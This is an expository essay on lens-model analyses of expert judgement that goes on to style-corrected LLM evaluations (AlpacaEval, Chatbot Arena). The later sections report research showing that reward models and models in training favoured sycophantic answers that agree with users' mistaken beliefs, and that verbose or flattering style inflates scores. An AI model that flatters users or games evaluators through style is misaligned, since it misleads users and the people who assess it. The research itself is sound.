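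Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, went about it the other way round. Instead of testing textbook rules against the diagnoses, he took rules that he had earlier detected in the clinicians' own ratings and checked whether they also predicted the diagnoses. Both rules concern scatter, meaning how far a patient's scores on related scales lie from their average:

$$\text{scatter} = \sqrt{\sum_k (X_k - \bar{X})^2}$$

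One rule uses the scatter among the five scales associated with psychosis, and the other uses the scatter among the four associated with neurosis. Suppose one patient scores 60 on two psychotic scales and another scores 80 on one and 40 on the other. A linear model that weights the two scales equally cannot distinguish them. But under the diagnostic system of the time, a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so the second patient was more likely to receive that diagnosis. High scatter among the neurotic scales pointed towards neurosis for the same reason.

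Ganzach added both scatter measures to the five-scale linear formula, which nobody had improved with a nonlinear rule. When he fitted the enlarged formula to a separate set of about 400 patients and tested it on Meehl's 861, the additions raised validity from 0.44 to 0.46. When he fitted it to Meehl's patients and tested it on the others, validity rose from 0.41 to 0.45.

One worry was that some hospital staff had seen the MMPI results before making the diagnosis, so the scatter rules might have predicted how those staff read a profile rather than the patient's condition. But the rules worked at least as well for the 300 patients whose diagnosis did not draw on the test as for the rest.

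The same rules largely explain which clinicians had valid residuals. Clinicians who relied more on scatter tended to have a higher $C$, with a multiple correlation of 0.62. So the residual did contain real skill, which Ganzach identified. Adding the two scatter measures to the list of cues moves that skill into the proxy part.

Dawes drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data on the same patients and four other data sets. In 1971 he, like Goldberg, had credited the success of models of judges to the judges' underlying policy. By 1979 he had noticed that the usual comparison of model with judge could not establish this. If the judge's policy makes the model good, the judge's weights should do better than weights chosen without the judge.

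He and Corrigan had therefore built 10,000 models with random weights for each task. They chose only the sign of each weight in advance, so that each cue counted in the sensible direction. They also tried giving all the cues equal weight.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
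| Student grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges did better than the judges in all five tasks. But random weights did about as well as the models overall, and equal weights always did better. Only five of the 29 clinicians were more accurate than the equal-weight formula. Dawes's explanation was that weighted sums are insensitive to their weights. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate at 0.80.

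A weighted sum can closely track a criterion even when the criterion is nonlinear. In the ellipse experiment, the psychologists Yntema and Torgerson computed the true values by multiplying size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the three still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because the value went up whenever any one of the three did.

On this account, people contribute by knowing what to look for. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived. A regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival, so the features contained valid information, though it took trained people to recognize them.

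The two positions are closer than they look. Ganzach showed that the linear model misses something real, but his own figures put the loss at 0.02 to 0.04, which fits Dawes's view that the loss is usually small. He also questioned how widely his finding would apply. The scatter rules worked because of how psychiatrists then defined psychosis, and a third nonlinear rule he had found in the clinicians' ratings did not appear in the diagnoses. Dawes's result does more damage to Goldberg's explanation, because it means that a valid proxy part doesn't show that the judge has weighted the cues well. An automated evaluator's proxy part may likewise track quality merely because the features it rewards happen to correlate positively with quality.

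### Five decades of lens studies

Meehl's patients are only one example, so estimating the usual gap between judge and model takes a meta-analysis. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, the models' validity was 0.09 higher than the judges' on average. That figure comes from their 2007 working paper. The version published in 2008 covers ten fewer task settings.

The average $C$ of 0.05 probably understates what residuals can contribute, because it counts unreported values as zero. Zero is the right value for many laboratory tasks, though. If an experimenter creates the criterion by adding random noise to a weighted sum of the cues, the criterion's residual is unpredictable, so no judge could have a valid residual. The average $C$ was 0.09 in the 48 field settings and 0.04 in the laboratory.

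Karelaia and Hogarth also left out studies of averaged judgements, so their result describes people judging alone, whose residuals contain the most random error. It doesn't cover the reversal that Goldberg found for his composite judge.

Measurement error complicates the comparison further, because unreliable ratings and unreliable criteria both lower correlations. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann tried to correct for this in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013). They selected 31 studies with 49 tasks, excluding those in which judges received feedback, and estimated what the correlations would have been without measurement error and other design flaws. When the reliability of the ratings was unavailable, they assumed a value, usually 0.90.

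The correction raised the judges' average validity from 0.39 to 0.45 and the models' from 0.46 to 0.62. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the models' advantage grew from 0.07 to 0.23, but the 0.23 compares corrected models with uncorrected judges. With both corrected, the advantage is 0.17.

Even 0.17 is probably too high. Part of it comes from raising $G$ from 0.63 to 0.77 to allow for unreliable ratings and criteria. But $G$ is the correlation between two regression predictions, and random error in the ratings or the criterion ends up in the residuals, so it lowers $R_s$ and $R_e$ but doesn't affect $G$, except in small samples, where it makes the regression weights less accurate. If we keep $G$ at 0.63 and correct only $R_e$, which Kaufmann and colleagues raise from 0.73 to 0.81, the models reach 0.51. Their advantage over the corrected judges is then 0.06, about the same as before any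 correction.

The models still lead after the correction, though the size of their lead is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped $C$ from the analysis because they considered it generally small, so the residual's validity remains unexamined.

### When the residual was worth keeping

The averages hide large differences between settings. Karelaia and Hogarth report both $C$ and the model's lead over the judge for several kinds of task and judge:

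| Setting | Average $C$ | Model's lead over the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter supplied the cue values | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to extract the cues themselves | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Cues unrelated to each other | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Cues strongly related to each other | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The model's lead over the judge shrinks where $C$ is higher, and it almost disappears for experts because more of what they knew lay outside the linear model. The experts were still no more accurate overall than the novices, partly because they faced less predictable tasks. For judges who extracted their own cues, Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that finding and reading the cues may itself be what makes a judgement accurate. For related cues, they point to people's ability to rely on one cue when another is missing or unclear, which fixed weights cannot capture.

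On average, the model did slightly better than the judge even in the settings that most favored the residual. So for a person judging alone, a valid residual was usually not enough to justify keeping all of it. The random error in it also had to be small, which Goldberg achieved by averaging.

The value of the residual depended on the patients as well as the judges. Goldberg reported the seven clinics separately, with the same 29 psychologists and the same 11 scales throughout. At one clinic with 181 patients, the averaged rating had a validity of 0.26, its proxy part 0.15 and its residual 0.27, so discarding the residual would have lowered validity from 0.26 to 0.15. At another clinic the residual's validity was −0.21, and discarding it would have raised validity from 0.19 to 0.30. That clinic had only 42 patients, too few for a dependable regression on 11 scales, but a small sample does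 not explain the result at the first clinic.

Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best judge without using the diagnoses. How closely a clinician's ratings followed the 11 scales, $R_s$, was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with the group was only a little more useful. Clinicians close to the average had models about as good as the group's, while the models of those further from it were either much better or much worse, and it was impossible to tell which from the ratings.

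## Analysts and managers: when the residual holds private information

Meehl's clinicians saw only 11 test scores, so their residuals could contain little but error. People who forecast for a living usually know things that aren't in any list of variables. A clothing buyer has handled the fabric, and a stock analyst may have talked to a company's suppliers. Some studies of business judgement excluded such knowledge by giving every judge the same short profile of each company. Others used forecasts that people had made as part of their jobs.

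### Two stockbrokers and 128 invented companies

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied how a stockbroker combines information. A broker with about three years' experience chose 11 factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation, including dividend yield, earnings trends and the price-earnings ratio. Slovic reduced each factor to two values, such as high and low, and invented 128 companies in which the factors varied independently. The broker and a colleague each spent nine hours or more rating the companies on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it.

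The separate effects of the factors accounted for 72% of the variance in the first broker's ratings and 80% in his colleague's, so a linear model would leave residuals of 28% and 20%. About a quarter of each residual came from patterns, in which the meaning of one factor depended on another. For instance, the first broker preferred a low dividend yield when profit margins were rising and a high one when they were falling. He explained that a company with good growth ahead doesn't usually pay a large dividend, whereas a high dividend makes up for poor earnings prospects. Two of the patterns, both involving trading volume, appeared almost identically in both brokers' ratings, so they were probably not due to chance.

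The residuals thus contained reasoning, but nobody can tell whether it was any good, because the companies were fictional and had no share prices to predict. The two brokers' ratings correlated at only 0.32, even though the first had recruited the second because they chose stocks in a similar way.

Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, recounts that Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn in 1917, when such ratings were used to predict the crop. A model of the ratings matched them closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It also showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how well the experts' own ratings predicted the yield, so their residuals may have been worthless or the part that best predicted yield.

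### Forecasts from a fixed list of cues

Later studies used real companies and outcomes. Wright asked 47 graduate business students to estimate percentage changes in the prices of 50 securities between 1970 and 1971. Ebert and Kruse had five security analysts estimate the returns of common stocks, and Mear and Firth did much the same with 38 analysts. Libby had 43 bank loan officers predict which of 60 large industrial corporations would go bankrupt. The table takes the judges' validities from Kaufmann and colleagues, and the models' leads over the judges from *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016).

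| Study | Judges | Cases | Cues | Judges' validity | Model's lead over the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 47 students | 50 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Ebert and Kruse | 5 analysts | 35 | 22 | not given | 0.06 |
| Mear and Firth | 38 analysts | 30 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Libby's data, reanalysed | 43 loan officers | 60 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The models did better in all four cases, as Goldberg's had with the clinicians. A linear model left large residuals in the estimates of Wright's students, but discarding those residuals still improved the forecasts. Models of the students' pooled judgements were also more accurate than the average student.

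Ebert and Kruse's models beat the analysts in 72% of the comparisons on 15 new securities. This is surprising because, according to Armstrong, Ebert and Kruse built each model on 20 securities with 22 candidate variables, and a regression with more variables than cases can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

Libby had originally reached the opposite conclusion. His loan officers were more accurate than the models of themselves, which won only 23% of the comparisons. Goldberg replied in the same year that a few companies with extreme values had severely skewed the cues. When he transformed the cues and repeated the analysis, the models won 72% of the comparisons.

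Skew in a proxy feature can make a residual look valid. Suppose that most companies hold between 0 and 2 dollars of cash for every dollar of short-term debt, but a few hold 20. A loan officer sensibly rates a company at 20 as only a little safer than one at 2. These extreme companies make a straight line fitted to the officer's ratings too flat, so it barely distinguishes a company at 0.5 from one at 1.5. The officer does distinguish them, and this skill ends up in the residual. Compressing the scale, for example by taking logarithms, moves the skill into the proxy part.

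Both analyses used the same loan officers' ratings. The apparent advantage of people over models in Libby's analysis came mostly from the officers' valid nonlinear use of the listed cues. The reanalysis may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, since it tested them on the same 60 companies it used to build them.

### Isolating a manager's intuition

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) offered a way to find out whether a manager's forecast adds anything to a good statistical one. A company that already has the statistical forecast needs to know this, and has no need to replace its managers with models of themselves.

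The analyst first fits a model that predicts an outcome, such as sales, from the variables in the company's database. The analyst then regresses the manager's forecasts on the same variables and treats the residual as the manager's intuition. Finally, the analyst tests whether this intuition helps predict the outcome when it is added to the first model.

Suppose the database model forecasts sales of 6,000 for a new jacket. The manager would normally forecast 6,500 for a jacket with this price and season, but forecasts 8,000 for this one. The difference between the manager's two forecasts, +1,500, is the intuition. If jackets with positive intuition tend to outsell the database forecast, and those with negative intuition tend to fall short of it, the manager knows something that the database does not record.

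This procedure measures the residual's validity directly. Intuition is uncorrelated with every database variable, so adding it to the regression raises the share of variance explained by exactly the square of its validity:

$$R^2_{\text{combined}} = R_e^2 + b^2$$

In five business forecasting situations, Blattberg and Hoch found that combining a database model with a manager's judgment always did better than using either alone. On cases not used for fitting, the combination's $R^2$ was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single input, an improvement of 16%. The average gain over the model alone was therefore at least 0.09. Since the square root of 0.09 is 0.30, the managers' residuals had a validity of very roughly 0.30 or more. The typical clinician's residual had a validity of 0.07, which would have added only 0.005 to $R^2$.

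Blattberg and Hoch also examined a rule that gives model and manager equal weight, which is attractive because nobody has to estimate the weights. If both forecasts have a validity of 0.70 and correlate with each other at 0.70, their average has a validity of 0.76, and $R^2$ rises from 0.49 to 0.58. The average does better because the errors that the two forecasts don't share partly cancel.

Valid intuition can still make a forecast worse if the manager gives it too much weight. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, write an expert's forecast as

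$$EF = \alpha + \beta\,MF + I$$

where $MF$ is the model's forecast and $I$ is intuition, which averages zero. Intuition adds its own variance to the expected squared error and subtracts twice its covariance with the part of the outcome that $\beta\,MF$ misses. With $R$ for the outcome, it therefore improves the forecast only when

$$\text{cov}(R - \beta\,MF,\; I) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{var}(I)$$

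When a manager adds 1,000 sales to a forecast on intuition, the adjustment improves the forecast only if, on average, more than 500 of those sales materialise. If only 300 of every 1,000 materialise, the intuition is still valid, but the manager would do better to cut the adjustment to 30% of its size.

Economic forecasters seem to have been in a similar position. McNees (1990), in *Man vs. Model?*, compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models by judgement with three models that ran mechanically. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. When McNees compared adjusted and mechanical forecasts from the same model, the adjustments helped more often than not. The forecasters also tended to adjust too much, so their residuals, though informative, carried too much weight.

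The evidence from sales forecasting is more mixed. Legerstee and colleagues cite one study in which managers' adjustments improved average accuracy at three of four companies, and another in which the unadjusted model often beat the managers. These comparisons don't test intuition alone, because an adjustment is the whole difference between $EF$ and $MF$. Earlier work with sales data estimated $\beta$ at about 0.4 on average, and half of the managers who answered a questionnaire did not rely on the model's forecasts at all. A manager who neglects a good model will make large adjustments, which may reduce accuracy even when the manager's intuition is sound.

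Not everything in $I$ is private information, either. Managers told the same researchers that they considered recent sales figures, even though they knew the model had already used them. Their "intuition" may therefore come partly from the same data as the model's forecast.

### Bias and information in price targets

Stock analysts publish price targets, which are forecasts of a company's share price, usually 12 months ahead. Comparing the target with the current price gives the return that the analyst expects. Loudis (2019), in *Expectations in the Cross Section*, splits this return into three parts. In the notation of the lens model equation, but in percentage points instead of standardised units, the split is

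$$S = \hat{Q} + (\hat{S} - \hat{Q}) + U$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the return predicted from public information, and $\hat{S}$ is the return that analysts typically expect of a company with the same public information. The gap between them is the analysts' predictable bias. Loudis calls the residual $U$ "information".

To estimate the parts, Loudis represents public information by 3, 7 or 15 company characteristics that researchers already use to forecast returns. Each characteristic's relation to analysts' expected returns can then be compared with its relation to realised returns. Analysts expected lower returns from value stocks, whose prices are low relative to measures such as the company's book value, than from growth stocks. Historically, value stocks have had the higher returns. Of the 15 characteristics in the longest list, 11 were related to analysts' expected returns in the opposite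 direction from realised returns.

Removing the bias is different from removing the proxy part. A standard length correction subtracts all of $\hat{S}$, including whatever length correctly indicates about quality. Loudis's correction subtracts only the analysts' misreading of the characteristics and keeps $\hat{Q}$, but it requires a criterion, in this case realised returns.

The residual held about 91% of the variance in the expected monthly returns implied by analysts' price targets. These returns had a standard deviation of 1.48 percentage points across companies, compared with only 0.45 for the part that seven characteristics predicted. $R_s$ was therefore about 0.30, whereas the typical clinician's was 0.77.

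Investors reacted to both the bias and the information. When the information component was one standard deviation higher, the share's return in the month of the announcement was about 5 percentage points higher. The price then drifted up about another point over the next 12 months, which suggests that investors had underreacted. When the bias was one standard deviation higher, the return in the announcement month was about 1 point higher, so investors had corrected for only part of the bias. That gain disappeared within three to six months. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the drift, because returns after the announcement month fell with bias, but the relation was statistically significant only among the smallest and largest fifths of companies.

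The choice of criterion matters because the bias would look like a valid signal if measured against returns in the announcement month, when investors act on price targets, but the signal is gone six months later. The 5-point association for information may also overstate what analysts contributed, since news during the month could have moved both the share price and the target. The later drift is better evidence because it came after the target. A portfolio that held the tenth of shares with the most favourable information and bet against the tenth with the least favourable earned an average of 1.12% a month.

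Loudis also regressed each month's returns on the returns analysts had expected the month before. Each additional percentage point of expected return was associated with 0.14 points of actual return. Adding the 15 characteristics to the regression raised the figure to 0.15 and made the estimate more precise. Because this regression holds the characteristics constant, 0.15 is the effect of the residual alone. The residual therefore did help predict the next month's returns, but each point of it corresponded to only about a seventh of a point of actual return. An investor who added the whole residual to a forecast would have made larger squared errors than one who ignored it, because adding all of it reduces squared error only when the coefficient is above one half. Adding about 15% of it would have reduced the errors slightly.

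The residual $U$ can contain bias as well as private information. Analysts have reasons to be optimistic, such as winning investment-banking business or pleasing the managers of the companies they cover. If an analyst's bank is seeking business from one particular company, no list of characteristics will capture that, and the extra optimism will end up in $U$. Loudis's framework allows for this kind of noise but cannot separate it from the information.

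### What the judges knew beyond the list

Like Meehl's clinicians, the students, analysts and loan officers in the earlier table had only the listed cues. A manager at work can also use facts that the regression lacks. The higher validity of managers' residuals therefore comes at least partly from this extra information rather than from greater skill.

A study of advertising sales at *Time* magazine shows how an experiment can take that opportunity away. Ashton, Ashton and Davis asked 13 experienced managers to forecast a year's advertising pages from one to three quarters of data. They shuffled the years and did not say which year each set of data came from. As Armstrong points out, this deprived the managers of information they would have had in practice. Models of the managers made smaller errors than the managers did in 11 of the 13 cases.

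Interviewers in the Israeli military had more information. Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman compared 116 interviewers' ratings of how likely 26,197 conscripts were to succeed with the conscripts' later disciplinary offences. The ratings had a validity of 0.230, while models with six variables reached 0.216. Armstrong argues that the models did worse because they consistently applied the interviewers' bad rule of giving credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with discipline.

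But the interviewers followed the same rule, so the rule cannot explain why they beat the models. If their residuals had had no validity, then by the lens model equation the validity of their ratings would have been $R_s$ times that of the models, and therefore lower. To beat the models by this margin, the interviewers needed residuals with a validity of at least about 0.08. They had presumably noticed something about the conscripts that the six variables did not capture, though they may also have combined the variables nonlinearly.

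Meehl called a decisive fact outside the model a "broken leg" cue. A formula based on a racehorse's record will give the same prediction after the horse breaks a leg, though anyone at the track can see the injury. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that no researcher had found such cues to be a serious difficulty for models of judges. But most of the studies he reviewed had given the judges only profiles, so the judges could not have seen such cues.

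Information can also count as private only because the researchers left it out of their model. Roose and Doherty gave 16 agency managers 64 facts about each life insurance agent, then built models from only five of those facts. Any valid use the managers made of the other 59 went into the residual, unless the five also captured it. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the managers 0.08 ahead of their models, but Armstrong's review of the same study reports small gains for the models.

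An LLM judge is in the same position as the manager when the regression contains only length and formatting, so Blattberg and Hoch's procedure applies directly. One would predict quality from those features, add the judge's residual, and check whether the prediction improves on new answers.

None of these studies gave the same judges the same cases with and without outside information, so the contrast between profiles and real work could partly reflect differences in tasks and outcomes. The closest comparison is in Karelaia and Hogarth's lens-model data, where residuals were more valid when judges had to extract the cues themselves.

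Another weakness of the share-price studies is that they contain many judgements but few outcomes. Wright's 47 students all rated the same 50 securities over the same period. A correlation of 0.22 across 50 cases has a standard error of about 0.14, and adding students would not reduce the part of that error due to the particular securities and year. Share prices also tend to move together, so 50 securities provide fewer than 50 independent tests.

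The choice of companies also matters. Libby studied only large industrial corporations, and Loudis could study only companies for which analysts publish price targets. Within Loudis's sample, investors' underreaction to the information component was stronger for small companies, for companies with few analysts given their size and similar traits, and for less frequently traded shares.

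## Regressions on scores and votes without a measure of quality

Loudis could separate analysts' bias from their information because share prices eventually moved. Most regressions on chatbot evaluations have no such outcome to compare with the verdicts. These studies regress verdicts from an LLM judge or from people on length, formatting and similar features, and treat the residual as quality. In the terms of the lens model equation, they estimate $R_s$ and the weights behind it, but they can't show how well the predicted part or the residual tracks quality.

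These regressions usually rank models rather than answers. Each model gets a coefficient that reflects how often it wins after the regression adjusts for the features. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels most of the random error in the verdicts, but the effect of a habit that isn't among the features, such as a confident tone, still counts as the model's quality.

### AlpacaEval at equal length

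Length-controlled AlpacaEval dates from 2024 and became the pattern for much later work. Dubois and colleagues model the judge's preference for model $m$ over the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(\Delta L / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

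where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens large gaps, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two as 0.96. Each model has its own length coefficient, $\phi_m$. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, because a baseline that is good at coding is harder to beat on coding questions. Dubois and colleagues estimate these difficulties once from all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients separately to each model's 805 verdicts, so that adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

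The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions over the instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length coefficient is 1, the instruction term is zero and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The terms add up to 0.26, which gives the model a 56% chance of winning. If the answers are equally long, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

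The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A preference-tuned version of the open model Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

The length correction also made the benchmark harder to manipulate with a prompt. The baseline model's win rate had varied by more than 40 points between the concise and verbose prompts, but with the correction it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate, however, still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the verbose one. The judge's verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether the correction missed some of the judge's bias toward length or Claude's detailed answers really were better.

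The regression estimates the effect of length from the instructions on which a model wrote unusually long or short answers. If the model writes longer answers where it is more accurate, its length coefficient will partly reflect that accuracy. In an extreme test, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would win more often at normal length. The published method penalizes large length coefficients, but this lowered the corrected rate only to 12.2%.

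One alternative is to compare answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes this method, called AdapAlpaca, because it treats win rate as a combination of desirability, which covers correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does depend on length. Matching avoids extrapolating to equal length, but a user who wanted the extra information would still count it as quality.

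The regression is still in use. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) evaluated personalised chatbots with a version that drops the instruction term.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced a correction for style in Li and colleagues' post *Does style matter?* (2024). The correction adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each feature is the relative difference between the two answers, rescaled to make the coefficients comparable. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one estimates a single length coefficient for all models.

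| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of length is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal. That advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena's rating scale. Lists appear to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

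The effect on the ranking also depends on the choice of features:

| Model | Votes alone | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On the harder prompts, removing both moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus can be 14th, 8th or 10th overall, depending on the correction, and the votes are no basis for preferring one of these positions. LMSYS justified the correction partly by noting that Claude ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested it should. The new ranking fits that experience better, but anecdotes are a weak criterion for choosing between rankings.

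In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone to its regression. The coefficient for length stayed nearly the same, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative one −0.043, while the number of emoji made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena had described the Llama entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

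A style feature such as tone can also be part of what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. An insult is the right answer to such a request, but subtracting a general effect of tone cannot distinguish requested insults from unwanted ones.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which introduced the benchmark Arena-Hard, applies the same kind of regression to the verdicts of an LLM judge. The length term is again the relative difference in length between the two answers, and the correction removes its contribution from each model's score. The coefficient therefore describes how the judge, rather than the voters, responds to length. Version 2 of the benchmark has separate sets of hard prompts and creative writing tasks. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes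 Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used this version with GPT-4.1 as the judge and reported the average answer length beside the scores, which let readers see how much longer a model's answers had become as its score rose.

### The Arena's corrections in 2026

The site, now called Arena, still uses a Bradley–Terry regression with extra features for style control, according to its *FAQ*. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step in the leaderboard of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

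Arena has changed the correction for particular kinds of conversation. *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena returned its search leaderboard to a plain Bradley–Terry regression in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added two features for votes cast when a comparison interrupts an ordinary chat. One accounts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

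Removing the effect of position requires no measure of quality, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better. The second correction, for models from the same company, is harder to justify from votes alone. Such a model may win because its style is familiar, or because it continues the conversation more coherently, which is a real merit. The same problem is larger for length and formatting.

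In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that blends votes with a measure of factual accuracy, which has a weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that both this ranking and style control address the worry that people will choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented. Style control does so by estimating how presentation affects votes, and the new ranking by checking the answers for errors.

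### What the preferences reward

A short list of countable features leaves much of the score in the residual. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a much longer list to find out which features people prefer in answers. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 24 features, including truthfulness, politeness, concision and authoritativeness, and decided which answer had more of each feature or whether the two were alike.

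The regression has the form

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i f_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Sharma and colleagues estimated the weights by Bayesian logistic regression. They began with a prior distribution that treats each weight as probably small and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the data then shifted the weights. The result is a range of plausible values for each one.

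On 1,000 comparisons held back for testing, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did so about 72% of the time. The gap is smaller than the sampling error, so the regression on named features predicted these choices about as well as a large network given the text of the answers.

Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Two of the 24 labels recorded this, one for views the user had stated and one for views the user had implied. Sharma and colleagues combined them because their weights were hard to estimate separately. The strongest features changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points, with the other features held equal. Belief-matching stayed near the top when they left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature, although an authoritative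 tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The weight on belief-matching measures more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a good answer often should respect the user's preferences, as when they ask for a vegetarian recipe. GPT-4's labels for truthfulness are also imperfect. When the user is right and GPT-4 misses an error in the answer that disagrees, the weight on belief-matching will include some of the benefit of being correct.

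The residual is also hard to equate with quality here, because the 24 features include truthfulness, logical soundness and relevance as well as friendliness and an authoritative tone. An analyst could remove only the undesirable features, but would have to choose them by some standard other than the preferences.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model trained partly on these data favoured sycophantic answers. They first used the reward model that had helped train Claude 2 to select answers from a version of Claude 1.3 by best-of-N, with N up to 32. As N grew, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They were still more sycophantic than answers selected by the same reward model after a prompt asking for truthfulness. During Claude 2's training, both repetition of users' mistakes and feedback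 biased towards the user's opinion increased. Both were present before this stage of training, so the reward model cannot be their only source.

A further test used 266 common misconceptions, which provided the measure of quality that the regression lacked. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the preference for agreement, because the correction gave no explanation while the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction that explained the error, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People choosing between the same kinds of answers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

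For the hardest group of misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick one. The chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect selector would have chosen a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, so for about half of these misconceptions the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

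### Discovering features instead of listing them

A regression on hand-picked features leaves out any feature that nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* by learning the features from the preference data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a few features from a large learned set. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression measures how each one relates to the preferences.

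Across seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the predictive signal that an uninterpretable model could extract from the answers. Preferences differed between groups. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the paid annotators of Anthropic's dataset disliked them. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

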